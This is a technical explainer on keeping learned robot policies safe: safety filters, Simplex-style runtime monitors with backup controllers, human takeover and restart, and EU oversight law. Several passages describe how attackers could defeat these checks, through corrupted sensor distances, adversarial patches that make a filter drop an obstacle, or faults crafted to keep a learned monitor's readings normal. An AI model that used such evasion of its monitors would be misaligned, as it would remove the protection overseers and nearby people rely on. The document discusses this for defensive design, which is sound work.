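ATACOM pushes the robot back after it crosses a limit, for instance when someone bumps into it. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024), which develops the theory behind the method, this correction bounds the size of the violations that disturbances cause. The designer still needs a margin, because how large a violation a person could tolerate depends on what lies beyond the limit.

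### Filters under attack

None of the tests of AEGIS, Agarwal's filter or ATACOM included an adversarial patch or instruction. If an attack affects only the policy, these filters should handle the resulting commands like any other bad ones, because they correct the motion whatever its cause. But an attack that also alters images the filter relies on can defeat the filter too.

*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sow and Zhang, 2026) tested several filters on a simulated Unitree G1 while corrupting the distances the filters received. With random errors added, a filter that simply repels the robot from obstacles performed much worse, while a control barrier filter stayed fairly stable. Delaying the distances also affected safety, but the filters differed less. The study covers one benchmark task, and the researchers call its results preliminary. Random errors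 are also a mild form of attack, because a real attacker would choose the errors that do the most damage.

Crowding alone caused collisions with both filters. With five obstacles around the G1, neither filter had any collisions. With 15, the robot spent 35 time steps in collision under the barrier filter and 258 under the repelling filter. With 30, it spent 106 and 646. Some runs repeatedly reported "No Solution", though the team didn't measure how often. *Not an Accident* (2026) concludes that attackers can exploit weaknesses in existing humanoid safety filters to cause collisions.

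Several sensors can help if the filter doesn't assume that any particular one is uncompromised. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) presents such a filter for a drone. It assumes that an attacker may control up to a certain number of sensors, but not which ones. The filter tries every combination of sensors that could be uncompromised, calculates where the drone would be in each case, and discards combinations whose past readings don't fit the drone's motion. It then looks for a command that is safe in every remaining case.

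With five sensors, two of which may be compromised, there are ten combinations to check. Suppose two combinations remain on a robot arm, one placing a person's hand 30 centimetres away and the other 10 centimetres away. The filter has to use the shorter distance, which in the earlier example means slowing to 1.3 m/s. An attacker could use this caution to slow or stop a robot, but that is usually less dangerous than hiding a person from it.

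In the drone experiments, the filter kept the drone inside a fixed area and commanded zero velocity whenever it could find no solution. Tan and colleagues prove that the drone stays safe only if a solution always exists, and they note that under some attacks no command is free of risk. The method also requires enough sensors to determine the robot's state without the compromised ones. Three cameras looking at the same printed patch would not count as independent sensors for this purpose.

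### Hot water and other hazards of meaning

A robot can pour hot water on someone while its gripper, arm and kettle all stay at a distance the filter treats as safe. If the kettle is 30 centimetres above a hand and the filter's boundary is 10 centimetres from the hand, h stays well above zero throughout the pour. The water takes about a quarter of a second to fall, and no command to the arm can bring it back once it has left the spout. The filter models the kettle's outline, but not its contents or what happens when it tips.

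Gu, Cheng and Gao's *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* gives the similar example of holding liquid above electronics. Their system builds a three-dimensional map that records what each object is, and a large language model infers rules from it. The system turns each rule into a limit on where the robot may hold something, how it may move or how far it may tilt an object. A barrier filter enforces these limits along with the usual ones on distance.

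A limit on tilt can work the same way as a limit on distance. If a full kettle must not tilt by more than 20 degrees, h is 20 degrees minus the current tilt. With α = 10 per second, a kettle tilted by 15 degrees may tilt further at no more than 50 degrees per second, and one tilted by 19 degrees at no more than 10 degrees per second.

It is hard to determine when the rule should apply. A robot that makes tea has to tilt the kettle, so the limit has to lift when a cup is under the spout and return if someone puts a hand over the cup. The system also has to detect that the kettle is full and the water hot, which a camera may not show. A filter that keeps a robot away from people can't stay on unchanged while the robot helps someone into a coat. Agarwal limits the five-ellipsoid filter to hazards the robot has no reason to touch.

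Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, train a filter that takes the safety rule as a sentence, so nobody has to design a new function h whenever the rules change. The filter reduced violations in picking, wiping and stacking tasks, but it transferred only partially to versions of a rule it hadn't seen in training. Because the filter is a learned network, it can also interpret a sentence incorrectly in ways that are hard to predict.

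### Slow models that set limits for fast filters

A large model can infer that a kettle is hot or that a glass is fragile, but it can't do so 100 times a second. Designers therefore use it to set the limits occasionally and use a small, fast program to enforce them. In AEGIS, for example, a vision-language model names the obstacle once, and a filter runs at 20 Hz.

On Agarwal's laptop, naming the hazard took 1.15 seconds and finding it in the images took another 0.46. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.6 metres in that time. If the person came into view after the robot had started work, the limits would not account for them until the slow model had run again.

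Park and colleagues measured what happens when such limits go out of date. In their tests, obstacles took 1.5 seconds to move between two points during the task. One filter received the obstacles' exact positions at the start and never updated them, which imitates a slow but perfectly accurate model that runs only once. Their own filter located every object again at each step. The table gives the share of simulated episodes with a collision for each of the benchmark's four task groups.

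| Tasks | No filter | Limits set once at the start | Limits updated every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85% | 62% | 29% |
| Object | 49% | 50% | 14% |
| Goal | 90% | 91% | 31% |
| Long | 82% | 81% | 34% |

The limits were exactly right when they were set at the start, but they made almost no difference in three of the four groups. When the obstacles stood still, the same limits worked well, and on the long tasks they did better than the updated limits, whose positions came from imperfect images.

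Updating the limits took 49 of the 50 milliseconds in each control period at 20 Hz, on a workstation with two powerful graphics cards. At 100 Hz, the same update would take almost five control periods, so the filter would have to use positions that are a few periods old.

Park and colleagues identify the object the robot is supposed to touch by reading one small part of π0.5's own network, which puts most of its weight on the object the policy is reaching for. This takes less than a millisecond and saves the time of querying a large model. The filter ignores that object and avoids all the others. When the signal is unclear, it cautiously treats everything as an obstacle. However, reading this signal makes the filter depend on the policy it is meant to correct. Adversarial patches can attract this kind of weight, so a patch might make the filter drop the wrong object from its list of obstacles,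 which the paper doesn't test.

Running a slow detector more often may not help either. In Agarwal's tests with a moving hazard, collisions occurred in 30 percent of episodes with repeated detection, the same rate as when the hazard's position was never updated. To avoid confusing the hazard with another object, the program rejected any new position too far from the last accepted one, so it often rejected the correct position. Following the original object with the simpler image tracker reduced the collision rate to 22 percent.

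The slow model can also be wrong from the start. In six of Agarwal's 624 episodes, it gave the hazard a plausible but incorrect name, so the filter guarded the wrong object. The filter's calculations were just as precise in those episodes, and the mistake wasn't visible in the average collision rate.

It seems safer to use the slow model mainly to relax limits that start out strict. The filter could treat anything new as a person, keep the robot slow around it, and allow more speed only once the model has identified it as, for example, a chair. A late answer would then delay the robot instead of causing an injury. The model could still cause an injury if it mistook a hand for a glove and removed the boundary around it. The arm may well touch the hand in that case, and the fixed bounds on speed and torque would determine how hard.

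## Monitors that hand control to a backup controller

If a policy keeps pushing towards an obstacle, a filter that corrects each command has to intervene in every control period, and sometimes no safe correction exists. A runtime monitor can instead cut the policy off and hand the motors to a backup controller, a simpler program that engineers can check thoroughly. The difficulty is switching early enough for the backup to work without switching so often that the robot becomes useless.

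### Two controllers and a rule for switching

The standard design, the Simplex architecture, pairs a high-performance controller that is too complex to verify, such as a VLA, with a less capable but verified backup. A decision module switches between them.

In each control period, the policy and the backup controller each read the sensors and compute a command. The decision module predicts where the policy's command would take the robot by the next period. If the backup could still keep the robot safe from there, the module sends the policy's command to the motors. Otherwise the backup takes over and brings the robot back to a state well within its limits.

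Nobody has to verify the policy in this design, because its mistakes reach the motors only while the backup can still correct them. Developers can also install a new policy without repeating the proof. The idea comes from the computer scientist Lui Sha, who described it in the 2001 article *Using simplicity to control complexity*. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the architecture dates from about 1997.

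The guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module run in every control period. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the machine is unprotected if an operating-system crash stops either of them. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts both on a separate chip, so they keep running if the policy's computer fails.

### The recoverable region

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if the robot is within its safety limits at that moment. It is recoverable if the backup controller could take over from that state and keep the robot within those limits from then on.

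Suppose a wheeled robot is rolling towards a staircase at v = 1.5 m/s, and its backup controller brakes at a = 3 m/s². The robot needs v²/(2a) = 37.5 centimetres to stop. If it is still moving at 1.5 m/s when it is 20 centimetres from the top step, its state is admissible because it is still on the floor, but it can no longer avoid the fall. The recoverable region contains every combination of speed v and distance d to the top step for which v²/(2a) ≤ d.

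If the robot starts one metre from the stairs, the backup has to take over within 0.42 seconds. An alarm after half a second would correctly warn of the fall a sixth of a second before the robot reached the edge, but too late to prevent it. With only 25 centimetres left, the robot would go over the edge at 0.87 m/s even if it braked as hard as it could.

The monitor also has to allow for what the policy might do before the next check. If the policy can accelerate the robot at 3 m/s² before then, a monitor running at 100 Hz has to switch to the backup controller 41 centimetres from the stairs, and one running at 20 Hz has to switch at 53 centimetres.

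Sha's version used an ellipse to represent the recoverable region, according to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). A computer can quickly check whether a state lies inside an ellipse. But most robots have recoverable regions with more complicated shapes, so the ellipse leaves out many recoverable states and the backup often takes over sooner than necessary.

### When the model of the robot is wrong

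Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, calculated a closer-fitting safe region for a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path, as it might on a pavement. They calculated the region in advance, which took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup controller. Each check while the robot was driving took 0.028 milliseconds on average.

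In a simulation based on the same equations as the calculation, the monitor had to look only one control period (50 milliseconds) ahead. The researchers then introduced faults on the real robot as it drove in circles and varied how far ahead the monitor looked.

| Look-ahead | Largest distance from the path in any test |
|---|---|
| 50 ms | 11.4 m |
| 250 ms | 2.3 m |
| 500 ms | 1.1 m |
| 750 ms | 0.7 m |

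The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay, so the backup controller needed much more room than calculated. A proof about the recoverable region is only as reliable as its model of the robot, so engineers have to find the remaining margin by testing.

With a look-ahead of 600 milliseconds, the robot then followed an urban test track under the control of a neural network trained on human driving. Apart from brief switches at the start and end, the backup controller took over three times in three runs, for about a second at most. The robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path.

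The slowest of nearly 82,000 checks on the circular tracks took 4.1 milliseconds, almost 150 times the average. That fits within a 50-millisecond period, but it would span more than four periods of a 1 kHz controller.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and it has saved a pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

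The untrusted controller in this case was a person. The system repeatedly predicts the path its own recovery manoeuvre would take, compares that path with a terrain map, and takes over when the path comes too close to the ground.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable, to find out when an intervention would feel unnecessary. The designers concluded that if the system took over with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, an alert pilot would already have reacted.

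ASTM has since published a standard for Simplex designs in unmanned aircraft, and the second version also allows filters. Household robots are harder to protect in this way. The F-16's system has a map of the ground and a manoeuvre that pilots know and trust, but people in a kitchen move around, and no single manoeuvre is always safe.

### Monitors for learned policies

A monitor can calculate from distance and speed whether a robot will stop before a staircase. No such formula exists for detecting a missed grasp or a book about to be put in the wrong place. Researchers therefore train monitors to give the robot's behaviour a failure score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A high score suggests the task is going wrong, but it doesn't show whether a backup controller can still recover.

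*SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that computes a failure score from a VLA's internal features, the numbers the VLA computes just before choosing an action. The researchers trained the network on successful and failed runs, without marking when each failure began. It runs in less than a millisecond, but it needs new features from the VLA to update the score. If the VLA runs only once every half second, the score can be up to half a second old.

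The team tested the monitor on a Franka arm with 13 tasks, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The monitor scored a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success 87 percent of the time on tasks from its training and 64 percent of the time on new ones. Guessing would give 50 percent. If the scores for successful and failed runs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of successful runs would catch just under half of the failures on familiar tasks and about one in eight on new ones.

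The method lets a designer choose what share of successful runs may cause a false alarm, but the guarantee holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate exceeded the chosen level in three of five test settings, including the real arm.

In one simulation, the monitor predicted 40 percent of failures after the first timestep. It probably detected a situation in which the policy tends to fail, since there had hardly been time for a dangerous movement. Such an early warning is useful if the robot can request help before it starts. In the examples shown from the real arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

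*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the movements of the robot and the objects. Its monitor learns only from successful demonstrations, 50 for each of ten simulated tasks, and estimates how likely the current movements would be if the task were going well. It takes 87 milliseconds to process an image, including 50 to find the outlines of the objects. A robot at 100 Hz sends about nine commands in that time. With the camera delay that Wu and colleagues measured added, an arm moving at 1 m/s would travel about 14 centimetres before the alarm and another 5 while braking.

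The simulated tests covered three faults: a gripper that stayed open, an object that slipped, and an arm that headed for the wrong compartment. On average, the monitor ranked an abnormal moment above a normal one 93 percent of the time. On a real Franka arm, it stopped π0 when someone closed the drawer the robot was about to use. The trials on the real arm were demonstrations and did not measure detection or false-alarm rates. The monitor tracks only the objects named in the task, so it might not detect a hand that enters the scene without moving any of them.

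The same study asked three general vision-language models from 2025 to score the robot's behaviour once a second.

| Monitor | Learned from | Accuracy (guessing = 50%) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Successful and failed runs | 87% on familiar tasks, 64% on new ones (real arm) | Under 1 ms, each time the policy runs |
| *RC-NF* | Successful demonstrations | 93% (simulation) | 87 ms per image |
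| Vision-language models | No robot runs from these tasks | 82–85% (simulation) | One score per second |

The vision-language models did little better than guessing when the arm headed for the wrong compartment, a mistake that seems to require understanding the scene to detect. Newer models may well do better, but speed remains a problem. A robot running at 100 Hz sends 100 commands between scores, and each answer can take several seconds to arrive. Such a monitor is better suited to checking whether the robot has picked up the right object than to stopping an arm in motion.

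### False alarms at 100 checks a second

A monitor that runs 100 times a second makes 360,000 checks an hour. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the average time between false alarms is

1,000,000 / 100 = 10,000 seconds,

or about 2.8 hours. A robot would have about three false alarms in an eight-hour shift.

If a dangerous fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and the monitor catches every one, it will still raise about 360 false alarms for each real one, and an operator will soon learn to assume that any alarm is false. For the monitor to raise only one false alarm in a year of continuous operation, the chance of a false alarm on each check would have to be about three in ten billion. Learned monitors are probably very far from that. One that checked ten images a second and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the normal ones would raise a false alarm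 every two seconds on average.

A persistence test requires several alarms in a row before the robot reacts. The table shows the test's effect at 100 Hz for a much worse monitor, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per check.

| Alarms required | Average time between false alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 seconds | None |
| Two in a row | 2.8 hours | 10 ms |
| Three in a row | 116 days | 20 ms |

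At 1 m/s, an arm moves only 2 centimetres in the extra 20 milliseconds, but the delay is much longer with slower monitors. Waiting for three results adds about 170 milliseconds if Zhou and colleagues' monitor processes one image at a time, and two seconds if a vision-language model gives one score a second.

A persistence requirement can also delay the response to a real fault. If the monitor detects the fault in 90 percent of checks, it has a 73 percent chance of raising an alarm in each of the first three. If the rule requires three alarms out of five checks instead, the chance of meeting it within the first five checks is 99 percent.

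These calculations assume that errors are independent, but consecutive camera images are nearly identical. If a reflection causes one false reading and each later reading has a 90 percent chance of also being wrong, requiring three in a row removes only 19 percent of the false alarms. To outlast a half-second reflection, the monitor would have to wait half a second, which is as long as a person takes to react.

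Jäger and colleagues faced a similar choice in designing their monitor, which estimated how sharply the path was bending. Averaging over many points filtered out noise but could miss a sudden bend, while averaging over fewer caused needless takeovers. They chose the longer average for the real robot.

A gentler first response makes false alarms less disruptive. A robot could slow from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s at the first alarm and stop only if a second monitor also raises an alarm. It would then travel about 25 centimetres while a vision-language model took a second to examine the scene. If the alarm was false, the robot would lose a second or so of work.

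### Deliberate faults and shared blind spots

A monitor trained on ordinary failures may not recognise an attack. *SAFE*'s network learns how a policy's features look when the robot drops a pot or misses a grasp, but an attacker can search for a patch that causes harm while keeping those features normal. A monitor trained only on successes doesn't need examples of attacks, but a smooth drift of a millimetre per command may still score as likely enough not to trigger it. Neither study tested its monitor against an attacker.

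Zhou and colleagues' monitor may be better at catching altered instructions. Its best result, 97 percent, was on an arm that headed for the wrong compartment, which is similar to a robot putting a bowl in the wrong place because its instruction was altered. But the monitor would need to get the original instruction from a source the attacker can't change.

Monitors can also fail on the same inputs as the policy. *SAFE*'s network depends on the policy's own features, and Zhou and colleagues' monitor uses one of π0's two cameras. Simple checks on joint speed and torque don't depend on the cameras or on recognising an attack, so they can still trigger the backup when a learned monitor misses an attack. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the same principle for drones, where the backup takes over when the drone violates its safety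 limits, whether because of a fault or an attack.

A monitor should also check its own inputs. Hobbs and colleagues recommend looking for sensor readings that are out of date or outside a reasonable range. For example, if a person's reported position jumps by two metres in 10 milliseconds, the reading must be wrong, because the person would have to be moving at 200 m/s. An attacker who changes the readings gradually could still pass this test. *S3A* therefore monitors the computer's behaviour as well as the machine's motion, so it may notice an intrusion before the motion becomes unsafe.

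After an attack, the monitor shouldn't return control to the policy just because the robot is safe again. The patch may still be on the table, and the policy would repeat the same movement. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" systems, in which the backup keeps control until a separate condition is met. For a suspected attack, the system could require a person to inspect the scene and reset the robot. However, an attacker who can trigger the monitor could then keep the robot from working.

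### When no backup action is safe

Simplex can't protect a robot that has no safe backup action. If a robot is helping someone out of a chair, it may hurt them either by letting go or by locking its arms while they lose their balance. On a humanoid, a safe-stoppability monitor can warn that a stop would be unsafe, but it can't create a better option.

Some recovery actions create new dangers. When an object falls from the gripper, Zhou and colleagues' system begins moving the arm back to its starting position. That makes sense for a dropped ball, but it is safe only if nobody is in the way.

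Designers can provide several backup controllers so that the robot can recover from more states. Jäger and colleagues used a slow controller that could recover from more situations and a faster one that returned the robot to its path sooner. With a look-ahead of 500 milliseconds, each kept the real robot within its one-metre limit when used alone. When the two were combined, the robot exceeded the limit three times, which the researchers traced to direct switches to the faster backup. Adding a backup therefore adds transitions that engineers have to test.

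Hobbs and colleagues describe another method, which works even with an unverified backup planner. Before the robot carries out each command from the policy, the planner must find a safe way out of the state it would lead to, and a separate program checks the plan. If the check fails, the robot rejects the command and follows the last plan that passed. A robot using this method would not begin to lift someone from a chair unless it already had a plan for lowering them back down. That plan would still depend on a prediction of how the person will move, which is much harder to check than the braking distance of an arm.

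## What people can still decide, and what the rules require

People chose every margin, threshold and speed limit described so far, usually long before the robot moved. Even someone who can't respond within a tenth of a second can make most of the decisions that determine whether a robot injures anyone, if they make them early enough.

| Time available | What people decide |
|---|---|
| Months | How strong and fast the robot is, and which faults stop it automatically |
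| Days | Where it works, how fast it may move there and where its sensors go |
| Minutes | Whether to give it a particular task |
| Seconds | Whether to stop it or take over the controls |
| As long as necessary, after a stop | Whether it may start again |

### Design and site set-up

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99 percent of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. Better training might reduce that to ten. Limits on speed and torque restrict the damage each mistake can do, even one that nobody foresaw, though they don't reduce the number of mistakes.

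Designers can also decide, for each hazard, what will intervene and how soon. If the robot traps a hand, a torque limit has to act immediately. If someone steps into its path, a scanner may have a tenth of a second. If the robot picks up the wrong parcel, a supervisor may have a minute.

Installers have to apply these limits to a real building. Suppose a wheeled warehouse robot brakes at 3 m/s², and its scanner needs 0.1 seconds to trigger a stop. At the end of one aisle, shelves hide anyone approaching until they are 1.2 metres from the robot. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the robot can stop before they meet only if it is moving no faster than about 1.2 m/s. If the installers move the shelves so that the scanner detects people 2 metres away, the limit rises to 1.9 m/s. They have time to measure the aisle, test the robot with a dummy and change the limit if it performs badly.

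### Approving a task and withdrawing approval

A ten-minute task at 100 Hz involves 60,000 commands, and the person who approves it sees none of them. That person can check that the area is clear, that the robot isn't holding a blade and that the instruction is the one they gave. This last check can catch an altered instruction only if the screen shows the text that reaches the policy.

An approval restricts the robot only if something enforces it. A warehouse could attach a permitted area, a list of objects and an expiry time to each task, and a program outside the robot's policy could check its movements against them. Without that check, the robot may safely move a box that nobody asked it to move. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) distinguishes safety from permission, and withdrawn permission from a fault.

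If a person cancels a task halfway through, the robot may be holding something heavy or be in an awkward position. Stopping there can create a new danger, so engineers have to decide in advance how the robot should end each part of the task. For a robot taking a box off a high shelf, the plan might look like this:

| When the person cancels | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| The arm is reaching into the shelf | Stop, then slowly withdraw the arm if the way is clear |
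| The box is halfway off the shelf | Push it back until the shelf supports it |
| The robot is carrying the box | Lower it onto the nearest clear surface |
| A person is holding the other side | Hold still, and let go only when they confirm they have the weight |

Some factories already describe such exits using the PackML and ISA-88 standards, but Gill-Lakhowal advises them to check that these cover the robot's actions. If someone is in immediate danger, the emergency stop has to override the plan.

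Engineers can test the plan by withdrawing permission at random moments and checking whether the robot responds as they approved. If the robot responds dangerously during 5 percent of the task, 59 random tests have a 95 percent chance of finding the problem. Finding a dangerous moment that lasts half a second in a ten-minute task would take far more random tests, or a deliberate search.

The withdrawal of permission also has to reach the motors quickly. If the policy checks for permission only when it starts a new half-second action chunk, an arm moving at 1 m/s may travel another 50 centimetres before the robot detects the withdrawal. Checking in every control period at 100 Hz would reduce that distance to 1 centimetre, plus the distance the agreed exit requires.

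### Taking over by remote control

A supervisor who sees a robot about to fail may want to correct its movement instead of stopping it. With a robotic hand, switching control from the policy to a person can itself cause an accident. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a way to prevent this on a robot with two arms and two 21-joint hands. The operator wears sensor gloves and presses a foot pedal to take over.

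Suppose one of the robot's fingers is bent 60 degrees around the handle of a drill, while the operator's finger is resting at 20 degrees. If the robot copies the operator's posture as soon as they take over, its finger opens by 40 degrees and it may drop the drill, even though the operator didn't intend to let go.

Hand-in-the-Loop copies changes in the operator's hand posture rather than the posture itself. If the robot's finger is at 60 degrees when the operator takes over, it stays there until the operator moves. If they then bend their own finger by 5 degrees, the robot's finger bends to about 65. The method actually tracks fingertips rather than joint angles, because human and robot fingers have different proportions. At each step, it looks for a robot posture whose change since the takeover matches the change in the operator's hand. It also keeps the robot's fingers from colliding and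 its joints from moving abruptly.

For the arms, the program adds the speed of the operator's wrist to the motion the policy commands, so the correction fades when the operator holds still. Li and colleagues describe the result as a weighted blend,

executed command = α × policy's command + β × operator's command.

In a full takeover, the operator's weight β dominates. In "copilot" mode, the policy remains in charge and the operator only nudges it.

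The team compared this with switching directly to the operator's posture. One test used a drill and another a bread clip, which the robot held with a more open hand. The table shows the average jump in the hand's joint commands at takeover, then the results of ten trials of each task with the operator already in control.

| Measure | Direct switching | Hand-in-the-Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in commands, bread clip | 0.0438 | 0.00007 |
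| Jump in commands, drill | 0.0275 | 0.0003 |
| Time to pick up and place small parts | 52.9 s | 42.8 s |
| Repeated grasps with small parts | 8 | 1 |
| Time to pick up the drill | 15.5 s | 14.4 s |
| Trials in which the drill's trigger worked | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The jump fell by 99.8 percent with the bread clip and by 99 percent with the drill. Direct switching often made the robot drop what it was holding or release the drill's trigger, while the new method kept a stable grasp in nearly every trial. Operators sometimes needed a moment to adjust to the different finger mapping, which may explain the two trigger failures. Only two operators took part, so the gap between eight and ten successes could easily be due to chance.

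A smooth takeover doesn't shorten the time a person needs to notice a problem. The study didn't measure that time, and a foot pedal saves only the time spent reaching for a button. Takeover is therefore useful when a robot is about to put a part in the wrong place, but it is usually too slow when an arm is about to hit someone. The operator can also make the wrong movement. Li and colleagues warn that recorded corrections may include "panic-induced noise", which is a good reason to apply the robot's speed and force limits to human commands too.

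The corrections can improve the policy later. A policy trained on one hour of them did 19 percent better on average across three long tasks than one trained on an hour of new demonstrations. Copilot corrections generally worked best. Before the robot goes back to work, people should decide what the policy learns from a takeover and whether the retrained version needs a new safety assessment.

A robot can also request human help. *Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot that checks whether the robot has completed each step of its task. If a step takes too long, the robot waits for a person. The monitor only has to recognise a finished step, which usually looks much the same each time, rather than the many ways a robot can fail. It could therefore detect a freezing attack, unless the altered images also made it classify the step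 as complete.

With this system, one person supervised two robots making sandwiches. When the policy succeeded 40 percent of the time, the robots spent about 7 percent of the recorded time waiting for the operator. At 80 percent success, this fell to about 4 percent. The arrangement works because a robot can safely wait next to an unfinished sandwich. It wouldn't protect someone from a sudden movement made before the time limit expired.

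### Restarting after a stop

An emergency stop has to latch, meaning the robot stays stopped until a person resets it. The person who pressed the button may have walked up to the robot to free a colleague, and the cause of the fault may still be present. Resetting should only permit a restart, and starting the robot should require a separate action. Otherwise, someone who twists the button to release it could set the arm moving by accident.

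ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, requires a person to reset an emergency stop but allows a protective stop to end automatically, for example when a scanner confirms that somebody has left the area. In the walking experiment by Scalera and colleagues, even the best system stopped seven times during a 36-second task, so a manual reset after each stop would have been impractical. But if a monitor stops the robot for no obvious reason, it seems better to wait for a person to reset it, because nothing has shown that the danger is over.

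The person who resets the robot has to be able to see the whole danger area and should not be able to reach the reset control from inside it. A remote supervisor's camera may have a blind spot, so a second person on site might have to confirm that nobody is there.

The software has to discard its old plan too. If a robot stops halfway through a chunk and waits for 40 seconds, the remaining actions are based on an image more than 40 seconds old. Stored target positions cause a similar problem. If the target keeps advancing at 0.25 m/s for two seconds while the arm is held still, the target ends up half a metre ahead of the arm, which may lunge towards it on restart. The controller should set the target to the arm's actual position and get a new image before the policy runs again.

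Returning a robot to an earlier position can also be unsafe. The AgiBot system can rewind a robot through its last three seconds of movement so that the operator can correct a mistake. At 0.5 m/s, the robot would travel back up to 1.5 metres, through space that someone may have entered since. On a site with people nearby, the same sensors and speed limits should apply to the rewind as to any other movement.

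On a humanoid, the stop has to latch without cutting the power. The person resetting the stop then has to approach a robot that is still balancing, and may want the robot to sit down first.

### The AI Act and its move away from machinery

The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, override its output, and use a stop button or equivalent control to halt it "in a safe state". For a humanoid, that state may be standing still with the power on.

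Article 14 sets no response time. It requires oversight measures proportionate to the risk, which developers can build into the system or specify for its users to carry out. An automatic limit can therefore be part of human oversight, but the people assigned to oversee the system must still be able to intervene where appropriate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that standards for testing compliance were still being developed.

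Article 14 no longer applies directly to most robots. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few general provisions apply. The European Commission must now add corresponding requirements, including ones for human oversight, to the EU's separate law on machinery. An article also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standards, describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

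| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 applies to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, postponed from 2 August 2027; the new AI requirements for machinery are due to apply |

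As of December 2026, a new warehouse robot still falls under the 2006 directive, and neither Article 14 nor the main body of the Machinery Regulation applies to it. The testing company Intertek stresses in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that the regulation's January 2027 start date hasn't moved. For about 18 months after that date, the regulation will apply without the additional AI requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect of those requirements will depend on what the Commission writes.

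Some robots remain under Article 14. A surgical robot may be covered as a medical device, and a patrol robot may be covered because it identifies people remotely by their faces. Under a grace period for existing models, a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. It isn't obvious whether retraining a policy would count as a significant change.

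The future machinery requirements may not cover every learned policy either. They apply only to AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. For products, this means the AI must be a safety component or the product itself, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. The Omnibus counts AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it is used only for automation or convenience.

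A policy that moves boxes automates work, but its failure could also injure someone. The manufacturer might argue that the policy isn't a safety component because a separate safety controller prevents such injuries. If that controller contains no machine learning, the robot might also not need an outside assessment. An ordinary VLA used with a conventional safety controller could therefore fall outside the oversight requirements even after 2028.

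Industry and trade unions disagree about the move. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomes it because manufacturers avoid two overlapping assessments, which the technology association estimates would cost a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. The trade union federation industriAll Europe calls the move alarming and says it is more than a technical adjustment. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that effective human oversight must remain possible. The law does require a "consistent" level of protection, so the unions' main worry will be easier to assess once the Commission publishes its requirements.

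### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, already has rules on stops, learning systems and remote supervision. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop that acts as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Once someone presses it, the stop command must stay active until a person deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

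The regulation also requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them, so a manufacturer can't leave a fast arm unguarded and rely on an operator to stop it. The current directive has the same rule.

A machine whose control system has "self-evolving" behaviour and operates with some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the safety software's decisions. An outside body must assess any machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour that performs a safety function.

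The regulation's definitions don't cover "self-evolving". A policy that keeps learning after the sale clearly fits the term. It is less clear whether the term applies to a VLA whose training ended before the sale, although its behaviour in a new kitchen may be just as hard to predict.

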